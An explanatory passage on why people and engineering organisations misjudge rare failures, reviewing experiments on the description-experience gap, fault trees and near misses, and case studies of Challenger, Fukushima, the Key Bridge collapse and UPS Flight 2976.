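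### How large the gap is, and what causes it

The original 36-point difference was unusually large. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. The gap was 20.2 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but only about 7.5 when both options were gambles.

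An owner who can pay a fixed sum to eliminate a risk is choosing between a sure loss and a gamble, and the gap is wide in such choices. But an owner considering a larger spillway is choosing between two gambles, because a flood could still overtop the dam. Real protection usually reduces risk without eliminating it, so the smaller figure may be the better guide. However, Wulff and colleagues found that in choices with a sure option, the gap grew as the rare event became rarer. The problems researchers use most have rare outcomes with odds of 1 in 5 or 1 in 10, so applying any of these figures to a 1-in-10,000 failure is a long extrapolation.

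Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. The median person drew 20 times, and in 36 percent of trials at least one possible outcome never appeared, usually the rare one. But the gap remained when experimenters required 100 draws, and in trials where the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true odds. Another possible cause is recency, the tendency to give the latest draws more weight, but this appeared only when people chose when to stop drawing.

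The evidence is less clear on how people weight the frequencies they have actually seen. Of 32 published analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that samplers gave rare events too little weight relative to those frequencies, and 14 found that they gave them too much. People may not be weighting probabilities at all, since averaging the payoffs from each button and picking the button with the higher average would explain many of the choices. So there is good evidence that people who learn from a few trials neglect rare events, but it does not establish that experience makes people discount a rare failure when they have seen it as often as it really occurs.

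Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, asked whether the samplers were making a mistake. In their example, a manager can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. The new product is the better bet if its chance of success exceeds 1 in 6. If someone tells her that the chance is exactly 1 in 5, she should launch. But if she has only seen five similar launches, one of them successful, and starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, she should still put a 26 percent probability on the old product being better. Caution after a small sample is therefore partly a response to weaker information.

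Klingebiel and Zhu ran one experiment with 214 students and another with 299 online workers. Some participants drew their own samples, some read a record of another person's draws, and the rest read the same frequencies as exact odds. The last two groups differed only in what they had to infer, and the difference between them made up a third of the total gap between people who drew samples and people who read exact odds. The rest of the gap, between drawing a sample and reading about one, was not statistically significant in a simple comparison. People who worked from samples also responded more to the strength of the evidence and more often chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

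The authors also estimated how much weight each group gave to a stated or observed probability *p*, using a standard formula from prospect theory:

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, people weight probabilities correctly. Values below 1 mean that they give rare events too much weight, and values above 1 mean that they give them too little. The estimate was 0.78 for exact odds, at which a 10 percent chance would count as about 15 percent. It was 0.94 for records (about 11 percent) and 1.22 for people's own draws (about 6 percent). The estimates fall in the expected order, but their margins of error are wide and all include 1.

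This is a good defense of people who have seen a rare event once or twice, but it doesn't cover people who have never seen one. Klingebiel and Zhu told every participant which payoffs were possible, and their main analysis excluded choices made after fewer than five draws or after draws that showed only one of the possible outcomes. These exclusions suited their purpose, since nobody can weight a probability of zero, but an engineer dealing with a rare failure has usually seen only the good outcome. By the same method, someone who has run 20 trials without a failure should be about 81 percent confident that the failure rate exceeds 1 in 100. A lower figure would need other evidence, such as good data on similar equipment.

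Telling people that an outcome is possible seems to greatly increase the weight they give it. Klingebiel and Zhu note that earlier experiments that listed every possible outcome found little underweighting, and sometimes overweighting. A hazard list similarly tells an engineering team which failures are possible. If the experiments are any guide, the team is likely to give a failure listed with its probability due weight or more. The team is at risk of underweighting failures that it hasn't thought of, or that it knows only from experience in which they rarely or never happened.

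### Failures missing from the list

In the fault-tree experiments, even mechanics largely overlooked missing branches. Adding detail to the diagram had only small effects, but people judged the same causes to be more important when the experimenters presented them as two branches instead of one. An analyst who divides pump faults among five branches and puts all human error in one may therefore shift a team's attention toward the pumps without changing any estimates.

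Trust in the diagram's maker does not explain these results. A person who sees a professional-looking diagram may reasonably assume that it includes everything important, and so keep their estimate for "all other problems" low. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested this explanation by varying how credible the diagram's cover story was. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but those expectations caused none of the shortfall. If trust were the cause, engineers would be fairly safe when they drew their own diagrams, because they would know how much checking had gone into them. The main remaining explanation is availability, which affects the person drawing a diagram as much as the person reading it.

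The mechanics' result is worrying because they had presumably seen hundreds of cars that would not start and learned each time what was wrong, whereas a designer working on core melts has no such experience to draw on.

### Studies of engineers

Safety analysis often relies on people's estimates of how likely an event is, and Rae and Alexander (2017) note in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that experts' opinions carry more weight than other people's. There is little research on whether engineers deserve this trust, and the findings are mixed.

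Jeremy Gernand at Penn State University gave undergraduate engineers computer exercises in estimating risks, ranking them and making design decisions, and reported opposite results in two papers. In *A set of preliminary model experiments for studying engineering student biases*, Gernand (2018) reported that students were more likely to underestimate the risk of failure than to overestimate it, and that they expected too much from efforts to reduce it. In *A Set of Estimation and Decision Preference Experiments*, Gernand (2022) reported that students overestimated the probability of failure, and that their biases grew worse as systems became more complex. He submitted the second paper only eight months after presenting the first, so a change in how universities teach risk can't explain the reversal.

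The structure of the systems might explain Gernand's results, though this is only a conjecture. A single habit of mind could produce underestimates in some designs and overestimates in others. Suppose students start from the failure rate of a single part, say 1 percent, and adjust too little. If a machine needs ten such parts to work, its true failure probability is 9.6 percent and they will guess too low. If it fails only when two independent parts fail together, the true figure is 1 in 10,000 and they will guess too high. Both errors grow as parts are added.

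Working engineers often record their judgments in a *risk matrix*, a grid on which they plot each risk by likelihood and consequence. The version in Siefert and Smith (2010), *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, has five levels of each and sorts the boxes into low, moderate and high risk. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk matrix input data biases*, tested matrices from industry for the distortions that prospect theory predicts. They found that engineers' likelihood scores clustered toward the middle of the scale and that their consequence scores were systematically too high.

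For a rare and severe failure, both tendencies push the rating up, which fits the finding that people overweight rare events when they work from a description. However, the data did not include the true probabilities, so the evidence for bias is the pattern of the scores. Unbiased engineers could produce a similar pattern if they fixed the worst problems before anyone filled in the matrix and didn't record trivial ones, because the remaining risks really would be middling.

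Geotechnical engineers have faced a harder test, in which their predictions were checked against the actual outcome. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably related, since all seven judged the same clay with similar methods, so the result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it would be if the errors were independent.

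Ranges that are too narrow don't show whether engineers lean toward safety or danger, because someone can be overconfident about a cautious estimate. But when an engineer's estimates are right on average, ranges that are too narrow make rare failures seem less likely than they are. Suppose she estimates the height at which embankments fail, and her errors average zero and follow a normal distribution but are twice as spread out as she believes. If she builds an embankment to a height that she calculates has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the real chance is about 1 in 16, roughly sixty times higher.

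In a survey that gave 204 project managers the same case, the more overconfident ones were less aware of risks and assessed them more optimistically. When the managers judged whether the project would succeed, they considered how likely each risk was but not how much damage it would do, so they gave severe failures too little weight.

Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok report in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* that engineers in the Netherlands often have the impression that the legally required method overestimates the failure probabilities of flood defenses. The researchers therefore had experts estimate these probabilities for dikes along the Dutch Rhine and compared the estimates with the model's results. The engineers may doubt the official figures because they know things the model leaves out, such as how a particular dike behaves at high water.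 But an engineer may also doubt them after watching dikes for thirty years without seeing one fail, much like the students who pressed a button a few times and never saw the rare payoff. Comparing the experts' estimates with the model's results doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Close calls

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Near misses are more common than failures, so in principle they should help when there are few failures to learn from. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organizations miss this chance to learn by counting near misses as successes.

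In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed, though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. In a later experiment by the same researchers, all participants saw data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group more often chose the riskier option. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so people can give a failure too little weight even after calculating its probability correctly.

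Whether people should feel safer after surviving a close call depends on how well they knew the odds beforehand. Suppose a spacecraft flies through debris several times, and engineers think the chance of losing it in each encounter is equally likely to be 40 percent or 5 percent. Before any encounter, their overall estimate is 22.5 percent. After three encounters without a loss, the 5 percent figure is about four times as likely as the 40 percent figure, so their estimate should fall to about 12 percent and they are right to feel safer. If good test data had already established the 40 percent figure, surviving three encounters should not change their estimate.

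The wording of a report may matter as much as the statistics. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reprints a summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful. An organization can easily choose which description goes into its incident reports. Over years, the reassuring description can lead people to accept a warning sign as routine, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

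### From students to design teams

The most obvious difference between a student pressing buttons for a few cents and a team designing a spillway is the stakes. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the gap, but the sums were tiny, so this is weak evidence that the results would hold at higher stakes. Practice did reduce the gap, which suggests that people who make such decisions for a living may do somewhat better.

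The source of information is probably a more important difference. Most participants learned from either a description or experience, while engineers have both. An engineer can read a failure rate in a handbook and also remember that her own pumps have always started. According to Wulff and colleagues, people often choose best when they have both sources. That is encouraging if the handbook covers the failure, but for a new design it may not, which leaves the engineer with only her memory.

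Experts may also use numbers differently. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store both exact figures and a rough meaning, or gist, such as "this could kill the crew", and that experts rely more on the gist. *The Role of Expertise in Risky Engineering Decisions* tested the theory's predictions by giving a hypothetical engineering decision to 41 experts at NASA and 233 non-experts recruited online. If the theory is right, researchers can't estimate how experts judge risk simply by scaling down results from students. Experts may demand more protection than the expected loss warrants if their gist is "this could kill the crew", or refuse any protection if it is "this never happens".

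Teams, reviewers and managers also shape design decisions. A second reviewer can catch an omission, and a manager can overrule a sound estimate, as happened at NASA. Experiments on individuals miss both effects, so they are better evidence about people's initial judgments than about an organization's final decisions.

### Tests of remedies

If small samples cause much of the trouble, simulators can help by giving people larger ones. An operator could watch a thousand simulated years of a plant's operation in an afternoon. Wulff and colleagues describe work by Hogarth and Soyer in which people with little statistical training made accurate inferences after watching simulated outcomes one at a time, and many preferred this to a description. However, a simulator produces only the failures that somebody programmed into it, so it can correct the weight people give to known failures but not to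 unknown ones.

There is some evidence that training can reduce bias in professionals. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the national risk analysts in one European country, along with a matched group of master's students. These analysts assess threats such as war and pandemics, and governments use their forecasts to allocate money. The training reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. This could help a team that has decided its design is safe. A less biased search for evidence is a step toward better estimates of rare events, but it does not guarantee them.

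The *premortem* is meant to find causes of failure that a team would otherwise overlook. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method, hoped it would also encourage people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. The experimental evidence for it is narrower than its reputation suggests. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or merely possible, and set in either the past or the future. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete incidents, when the event was certain. The events were hypothetical and had no correct explanations, so the study does not support the 30 percent gain in correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome that advocates often cite it for.

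Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the method more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). Participants who held a premortem on a plan for handling a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than those who criticized it in other ways. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the Apollo estimate shows that engineers can also be far too pessimistic. People may also give a vivid story of failure too much weight, much as they do a fault-tree branch that has been split in two. A premortem is therefore best used to add failures to the list, with their probabilities estimated separately. A better test would compare the failures that teams list in premortems on real projects with what later goes wrong and with the lists of teams that use an ordinary review.

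## Cases in which planners set aside an unlikely failure

A premortem helps when a team has not thought of a possible failure, but in four well-documented accidents somebody already had. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the Shuttle's booster seals. The company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had calculated that a tsunami could be high enough to flood it. A ship had already hit the Key Bridge in Baltimore, and Boeing had reports of broken bearings in the engine mounts of its MD-11 freighters. The planners responded differently in each case, and they did not all make the same mistake.

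### The Challenger seals

Each Shuttle booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but it eroded them or blew past them on several flights before *Challenger*'s last. On one flight in January 1985, it eroded a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to the depth of a full radius, so officials reasoned that they had "a safety factor of three".

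Feynman thought this misused the idea of a safety factor. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The design has failed, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

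NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, which assumed that the depth of rubber lost was proportional to the heat of the gas jet raised to the power 0.58, a number chosen because it fitted data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice the value on the fitted curve and others were half. If the model predicted erosion of a third of the radius, this scatter alone would make two thirds plausible, and a further error of 50 percent would use up the rest of the supposed margin. Feynman saw plenty of room for further error, because the strength of the jet depended on holes that formed unpredictably in the joint's putty. Erosion depth also did not fully measure the danger, since gas could blow past a ring that had hardly eroded.

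The presidential commission on which Feynman served found that, on the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. They feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, but they had little data and could not quantify the risk. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Following it would have meant postponing the launch. A real repair was much more expensive, and after the accident NASA flew no Shuttle for 32 months while it redesigned the joint and made other changes. The expense of a repair helps explain why reviewers had spent years looking for reasons to accept the damage.

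Since 1982, NASA had classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. Its managers knew how severe a failure would be but underestimated its probability.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked how competent people came to accept damage to the Shuttle. She found the same sequence repeated over several years. Engineers noticed damage, acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought, studied it, found a reason to consider it tolerable and formally accepted it. The Shuttle then flew safely, and the accepted damage became the starting point for the next review. Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance. It doesn't require anyone to lie or break a rule, and on her account most of the people involved followed NASA's procedures conscientiously.

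Feynman was harder on the managers, who he thought exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Exaggeration explains their figure of 1 in 100,000 better than Vaughan's process does, because no series of reviews produced it, but her process seems to fit the seal decisions better, since each was only slightly more permissive than the one before. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would have changed little, because honest successors would have inherited the same baseline. Setting a limit on erosion before the first flight, and stopping flights whenever a ring exceeded it, would have helped more.

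Feynman found the same drift in the Shuttle's main engines, which a different group of engineers looked after. NASA's original rule let an engine run for half as long as two sample engines had run without failing. Then blades in a fuel pump cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at that time, which removed the factor of two. Some later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that they might be right, because cracks take time to grow and three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, none of which broke.

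### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its first licence for Fukushima Daiichi in 1966 with a design-basis tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby harbour six years earlier. It cut a bluff about 30 metres high down to 10 metres above the sea and built the first four reactors there. By 2009 it had raised the design tsunami to 6.1 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and had protected some of the seawater pumps accordingly. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the ground around those reactors to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level, and three reactor cores melted.

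In 2002 a Japanese government body for earthquake research concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone that runs past Fukushima. It put the chance at about 20 percent in 30 years for the whole zone and about 6 percent for any one stretch. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and obtained a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. In July of that year Sakae Muto, then a deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineering society for further study before building any defences. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre result to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

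The forecast was open to reasonable doubt. Historical records showed no earthquake of this kind off Fukushima, and the research body had given its forecast a low confidence grade. Another government council had not adopted the forecast for its disaster planning. According to the government's accident investigation committee, a sea wall would have taken about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen.

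Doubt about a forecast lowers its weight, but it does not reduce it to nothing. If *p* is the yearly chance of an earthquake on the stretch off Fukushima, the research body's 6 percent gives

1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.06, so *p* ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500 a year. Suppose a sceptical manager gives the forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and thinks that half of such earthquakes would flood the reactors' ground. The result is still about 1 in 10,000 a year, twice the rate that the Reactor Safety Study had given for core melts from every cause together. This is a rough sum with invented discounts. It does show how sceptical TEPCO would have had to be to set the tsunami aside altogether.

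Other protections besides a sea wall were available. The one backup generator that kept working was air-cooled and stood on slightly higher ground beside reactor 6, and operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe. Watertight doors, or a few generators and switchboards further up the hill, would probably have cost much less than a wall and taken less time.

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. The Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of criminal negligence in 2019, reasoning that the forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court did the same for Muto and Ichiro Takekuro in March 2025, by which time the third defendant had died. In a shareholder suit, however, the Tokyo District Court found in 2022 that the forecast was scientifically credible,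 that the executives had delayed acting, and that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. It ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025 because it did not think the forecast gave them enough reason to foresee such a tsunami.

In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to people who had fled the area. The actual earthquake, of magnitude 9, was far larger than the one in the forecast, and its tsunami came from a different direction. A wall designed from the 2008 calculation might therefore have left much of the site unprotected. This is a serious objection to the claim that TEPCO already had the information it needed. Its estimate of the water's height was good, but it was based on a different earthquake. The objection weakens the case for a particular wall more than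 the case for keeping electrical equipment dry, because watertight doors work whichever direction the wave comes from.

The courts were deciding on guilt and liability, which require more than a bad decision about risk. Which kind of mistake TEPCO made depends on what its managers believed. If they thought the 15.7-metre wave was close to impossible, they underestimated its probability. If they thought they would have to prepare for it sooner or later and chose to wait, they underfunded the protection. An internal TEPCO document from September 2008, which came out in the litigation, described tsunami countermeasures as unavoidable. This suggests that at least the engineers who worked on the problem expected to have to prepare, which points towards underfunding, but it doesn't show what the executives thought. The magnitude-9 earthquake itself was an omission that nearly all Japanese seismologists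 shared.

At the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres up the same coast and closer to the epicentre, the tsunami reached about 13 metres. The plant's owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above the sea, although the first estimate of tsunami height from historical records was only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president, had pressed for the extra height because of much older tsunamis in the region. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, leaving the plant less than a metre above the water. Seawater still entered the basement of one reactor building through the intake system, and only one of five outside power lines survived, but all three reactors shut down safely.

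Onagawa shows that a company could have chosen to build higher using the knowledge of the 1960s. It is weaker evidence that the choice was correct at the time. A planner who believed the 3-metre estimate would have called nearly 12 metres of margin over-engineering, and if the wave had been slightly larger, people might now cite Onagawa as another plant built too low. Hirai's advantage was that he looked further back in time than TEPCO, which had based its first design tsunami on a single recent event, much like the students in the sampling experiments who stopped after a few draws.

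### The Key Bridge

Maryland opened the Francis Scott Key Bridge across the entrance to Baltimore's harbour in 1977. The national design code of the time did not mention ship collisions, but the designers had considered them. They surrounded the two main piers with crushable concrete and timber, and added four *dolphins*, round structures meant to stop or deflect a stray ship. In 1980 the containership *Blue Nagoya* lost its steering about 600 yards away and struck one of those piers. The barrier stopped it, and the pier suffered only minor damage. The owner rebuilt the barrier to the original design.

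On 26 March 2024 the containership *Dali* lost power, passed the dolphins without touching them, and hit the same pier. Much of the bridge fell into the river, killing six road workers. The *Dali* was 984 feet long, while the *Blue Nagoya* was 390, and it displaced about ten times as much water. At the same speed it would have carried about ten times the energy, so the pier protection's success in 1980 was little evidence that it could stop a ship like the *Dali*.

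A method for noticing this had existed for decades. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, traces it to another collapse, that of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge in 1980. In 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published a formula for how often a ship can be expected to bring down a bridge. For each exposed pier and each class of ship, the engineer multiplies five numbers:

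AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

Here AF is the expected number of collapses per year and N is the number of passages. PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, PG the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier, and PC the probability that the pier then gives way. PF is an adjustment for protection such as dolphins. Adding the results gives the figure for the whole bridge. AASHTO says this total should not exceed 0.0001 a year for a critical or essential bridge.

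AASHTO recommended the calculation for older bridges in 1991 and again in 2009. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, never did it. No law required the calculation, and the federal highway agency could not require it either. Yet the method was known in Maryland. The state's highway administration, a sister agency, had served on the committee that developed the 2009 edition of AASHTO's guidance, according to a footnote in the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

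When the NTSB itself calculated the bridge's annual risk of collapse, it got nearly 0.003, almost 30 times the threshold. That is about one collapse every 350 years. With 3,775 passages under the main span a year, as in 2023, it is roughly one collapse in 1.3 million passages, which few people would find alarming. If the risk had been 0.003 throughout the bridge's 47 years, the bridge would have had about an 87 percent chance of standing that long, so nobody could have learned of the danger by watching the traffic.

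The risk had also changed over time. Containerships had grown a great deal since 1977, and a heavier ship raises PC, the chance that the pier collapses. The NTSB calculated the risk at the time the *Dali* struck. An assessment in 1991, based on the ships of that time, would probably have given a lower figure, perhaps low enough to be reassuring. The owner would have had to repeat the assessment as the fleet changed, and the regular inspections gave it no reason to. Inspectors rated the bridge satisfactory in 2021 and 2023, and correctly found its pier protection in place and working. They were checking for deterioration, so they did not assess the added danger from larger ships.

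The calculation would have required some staff time and data on ships, water depths and pier strength. Protection would have cost far more. The owner of the Delaware Memorial Bridge, about 60 miles away, began building eight large dolphins in 2023 for about $93 million. The NTSB reports that replacing the Key Bridge will cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion. At a risk of nearly 0.003 a year, the expected loss is about $12 million to $15 million a year, before counting deaths or the detours of 34,000 vehicles a day. Protection at the Delaware price would have been reasonable to buy if it removed most of that risk, though the two sites are not identical and the *Dali* missed the dolphins that existed.

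Stopping traffic was a cheaper measure, and it saved lives because police happened to be stationed at both ends of the bridge for the road works. After a warning from the ship's pilot, they stopped traffic about 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the workers. The NTSB found that if they had been alerted at the same time as the police, they might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up.

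The accident began with a loose wire in the ship's switchboard. The wire's label had kept it from going fully into its socket. No bridge owner could have foreseen that fault, but the owner could still have allowed for a collision like the *Dali*'s. AASHTO's formula is based on how often ships go astray, regardless of the cause, and harbours have long records of that.

This case fits the three kinds of mistake less neatly than the others do, but it is closest to underestimation by default. By leaving the 1977 protection as it was, the authority acted as if the risk had not changed since then. The planners had not omitted ship collisions, since they had built barriers against them, and they can't have ignored a sound estimate, since nobody at the authority had made one. The NTSB lists the missing countermeasures as contributing to the collapse and says the authority could have put them in place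 after an assessment. But the authority might instead have done the assessment and postponed new dolphins because of their price, in which case the mistake would have been underfunding.

### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo plane tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, along with its *pylon*, the structure that holds the engine to the wing. The plane rose no higher than about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area, killing three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

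The fault began in a small bearing at the rear of the pylon. Two side-by-side metal eyes, called *lugs*, share this bearing, and the attachment bolt passes through it. The bearing's outer ring, or race, had a groove on its inner surface. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that had started around the whole edge of the groove and spread through about three quarters of the fracture surface. The race split in two, then cracks formed in the lugs and both broke.

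Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known for years that these races could break. In a February 2011 letter to airlines, it described four such failures on three aircraft and said they would not endanger flight. A longer history came out at an NTSB hearing in May 2026. The table is based on Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). A cycle is one takeoff and landing.

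| Date | What mechanics found | What Boeing or the airlines did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Race broken in half, one lug bent | Boeing advised replacing the bearing at once and the surrounding structure later; investigators found no sign of a formal safety review |
| August 2007 | Broken race on a FedEx plane | FedEx told the FAA; Boeing approved the repair, possibly without knowing that the bearing had broken |
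| September 2007 | Broken race and a cracked lug, after 6,058 cycles | Boeing's safety review board judged it "not a safety issue" |
| May 2008 | | Boeing told airlines about a new bearing without the groove, but not about the cracked lug; UPS took no action |
| Within the next nine months | Three more bearing problems, one on a UPS plane and one with a deformed lug | Boeing treated the UPS case as part of the 2007 one |
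| February 2011 | | Boeing updated its letter, again leaving out the lug damage; UPS again took no action |
| June 2020 to December 2022 | Three more failures | Nobody reported the last one, on a FedEx plane, to Boeing or the FAA |

Boeing had three reasons for its 2007 judgment, which was the decisive one. Its analysis showed practically no growth in lug cracks. Boeing also reasoned that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine, and that mechanics would notice a broken race when they looked at the mount every 30 months.

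The second reason depends on the two lugs being independent safeguards, but they shared a bearing. When the race broke, the load on both lugs changed, so a single fault could weaken the part and its backup together. This kind of common-cause failure also invalidated the early reactor estimates. Boeing had some evidence of it, because the first report, in 2002, described a bent lug. An FAA adviser, Melanie Violette, testified that information about the actual lug crack of September 2007 never reached the joint review process, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with Boeing's appeal to an analysis of lug cracks. Boeing no longer has complete records, and its witnesses could not explain the reasoning.

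The inspections were also weaker than Boeing's argument assumed. According to AVweb's *NTSB*, a report on the hearing's first day, UPS's visual checks were due every 72 months, and this plane last had them in 2021. Mechanics greased the part in October 2025, weeks before the crash. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that the firm that did the 2021 checks said UPS had asked it to look for corrosion, not signs of a broken bearing. UPS replies that it relied on Boeing, which had called the existing inspections sufficient and had never added the more detailed procedure to the required schedule.

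Experience seemed to support Boeing. By 2014 operators had found seven failed bearings and no MD-11 had lost an engine because of one. By the method behind the rule of three, the highest chance *q* of losing an engine after a bearing failure that still fits seven harmless cases is given by

(1 − *q*)⁷ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.35

Seven harmless failures therefore could not rule out a one-in-three chance that the eighth would be disastrous. The evidence was even weaker than this suggests, because mechanics had found and repaired those bearings before the damage went further, so none of the failures showed what would happen if a plane kept flying.

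That year Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait 29,260 cycles instead of 19,900 before the first thorough structural inspection of the lugs and other parts. The change was meant to let airlines do more of their heavy maintenance at one time and keep planes in service. Boeing supported the request with a calculation of fatigue life from the MD-11's original certification. The FAA agreed without asking for more information, after a month's review that Newsday (2026) places in 2015. The plane that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, so the old schedule would have required an inspection before the accident.

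Even before the extension, the original schedule started too late to catch any of the bearing problems from 2002 to 2009. They had all appeared between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles, as the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, pointed out at the hearing. Both the original and extended limits came from an analysis of how long the lugs would last, and neither limit seems to have allowed for a broken bearing inside a lug.

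It is not clear how much protection would have cost. The FAA's order *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) grounded the MD-11 and the similar MD-10 and DC-10 after the crash. It covered an estimated 167 US aircraft but gave no cost for the inspections and repairs, because the agency had no definitive data. The bearings sit deep inside the mount, and inspecting them in detail requires removing the engine, so the main expense is probably time out of service. The better bearing already existed in 2008, but in its 2011 letter Boeing recommended it only where a mechanic found the old one unserviceable, and even then did not forbid fitting another of the old design. FedEx has returned its MD-11s to service and must now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles, while UPS has retired its MD-11s.

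Boeing's mistake was to underestimate the consequences of a broken bearing. It had listed this failure and expected more of them, so a better estimate of how often bearings break would not have changed its decision. It needed to find out what a broken bearing does to a lug, for example by testing one under load. As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not published a final report or settled the official cause. Its chair said at the hearing that it hoped to have answers by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). Until the report appears, much of the evidence comes from companies with a reason to blame one another.

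### The selection problem

All four accidents are in this section because they were disasters. Investigators searched the files afterwards, already knowing which warning mattered, which brings hindsight bias. They could show why a warning had too little effect: a drifting standard at NASA, a request for more study at TEPCO, a calculation that nobody did in Maryland and a wrong belief about a lug at Boeing. We cannot estimate from the same files how often planners who set a warning aside are wrong.

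At the UPS hearing, FAA manager Brian Knaup said that Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 safety reports a year. About half count as potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 of these lead to a mandatory order. That leaves at least 1,900 potential issues a year without one, though not all of these were dismissed, since Boeing and the airlines may have fixed many voluntarily. At the same rate, the FAA would have made more than 34,000 decisions not to issue an order in the 18 years between the 2007 judgment and the crash. The crash does not show whether the MD-11 bearing was the only fatal mistake among them, which would make the process look impressively accurate, or whether hundreds of other decisions were equally mistaken and the parts have not broken yet, which would make it look very bad.

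NASA's turbine blades are a case of the second sort, or possibly the first. NASA relaxed its standard for cracks in the blades much as it did its standard for the booster seals, but no blade destroyed a Shuttle. The blades are part of the recorded history of normalization of deviance only because Feynman looked beyond the boosters, the part that had failed.

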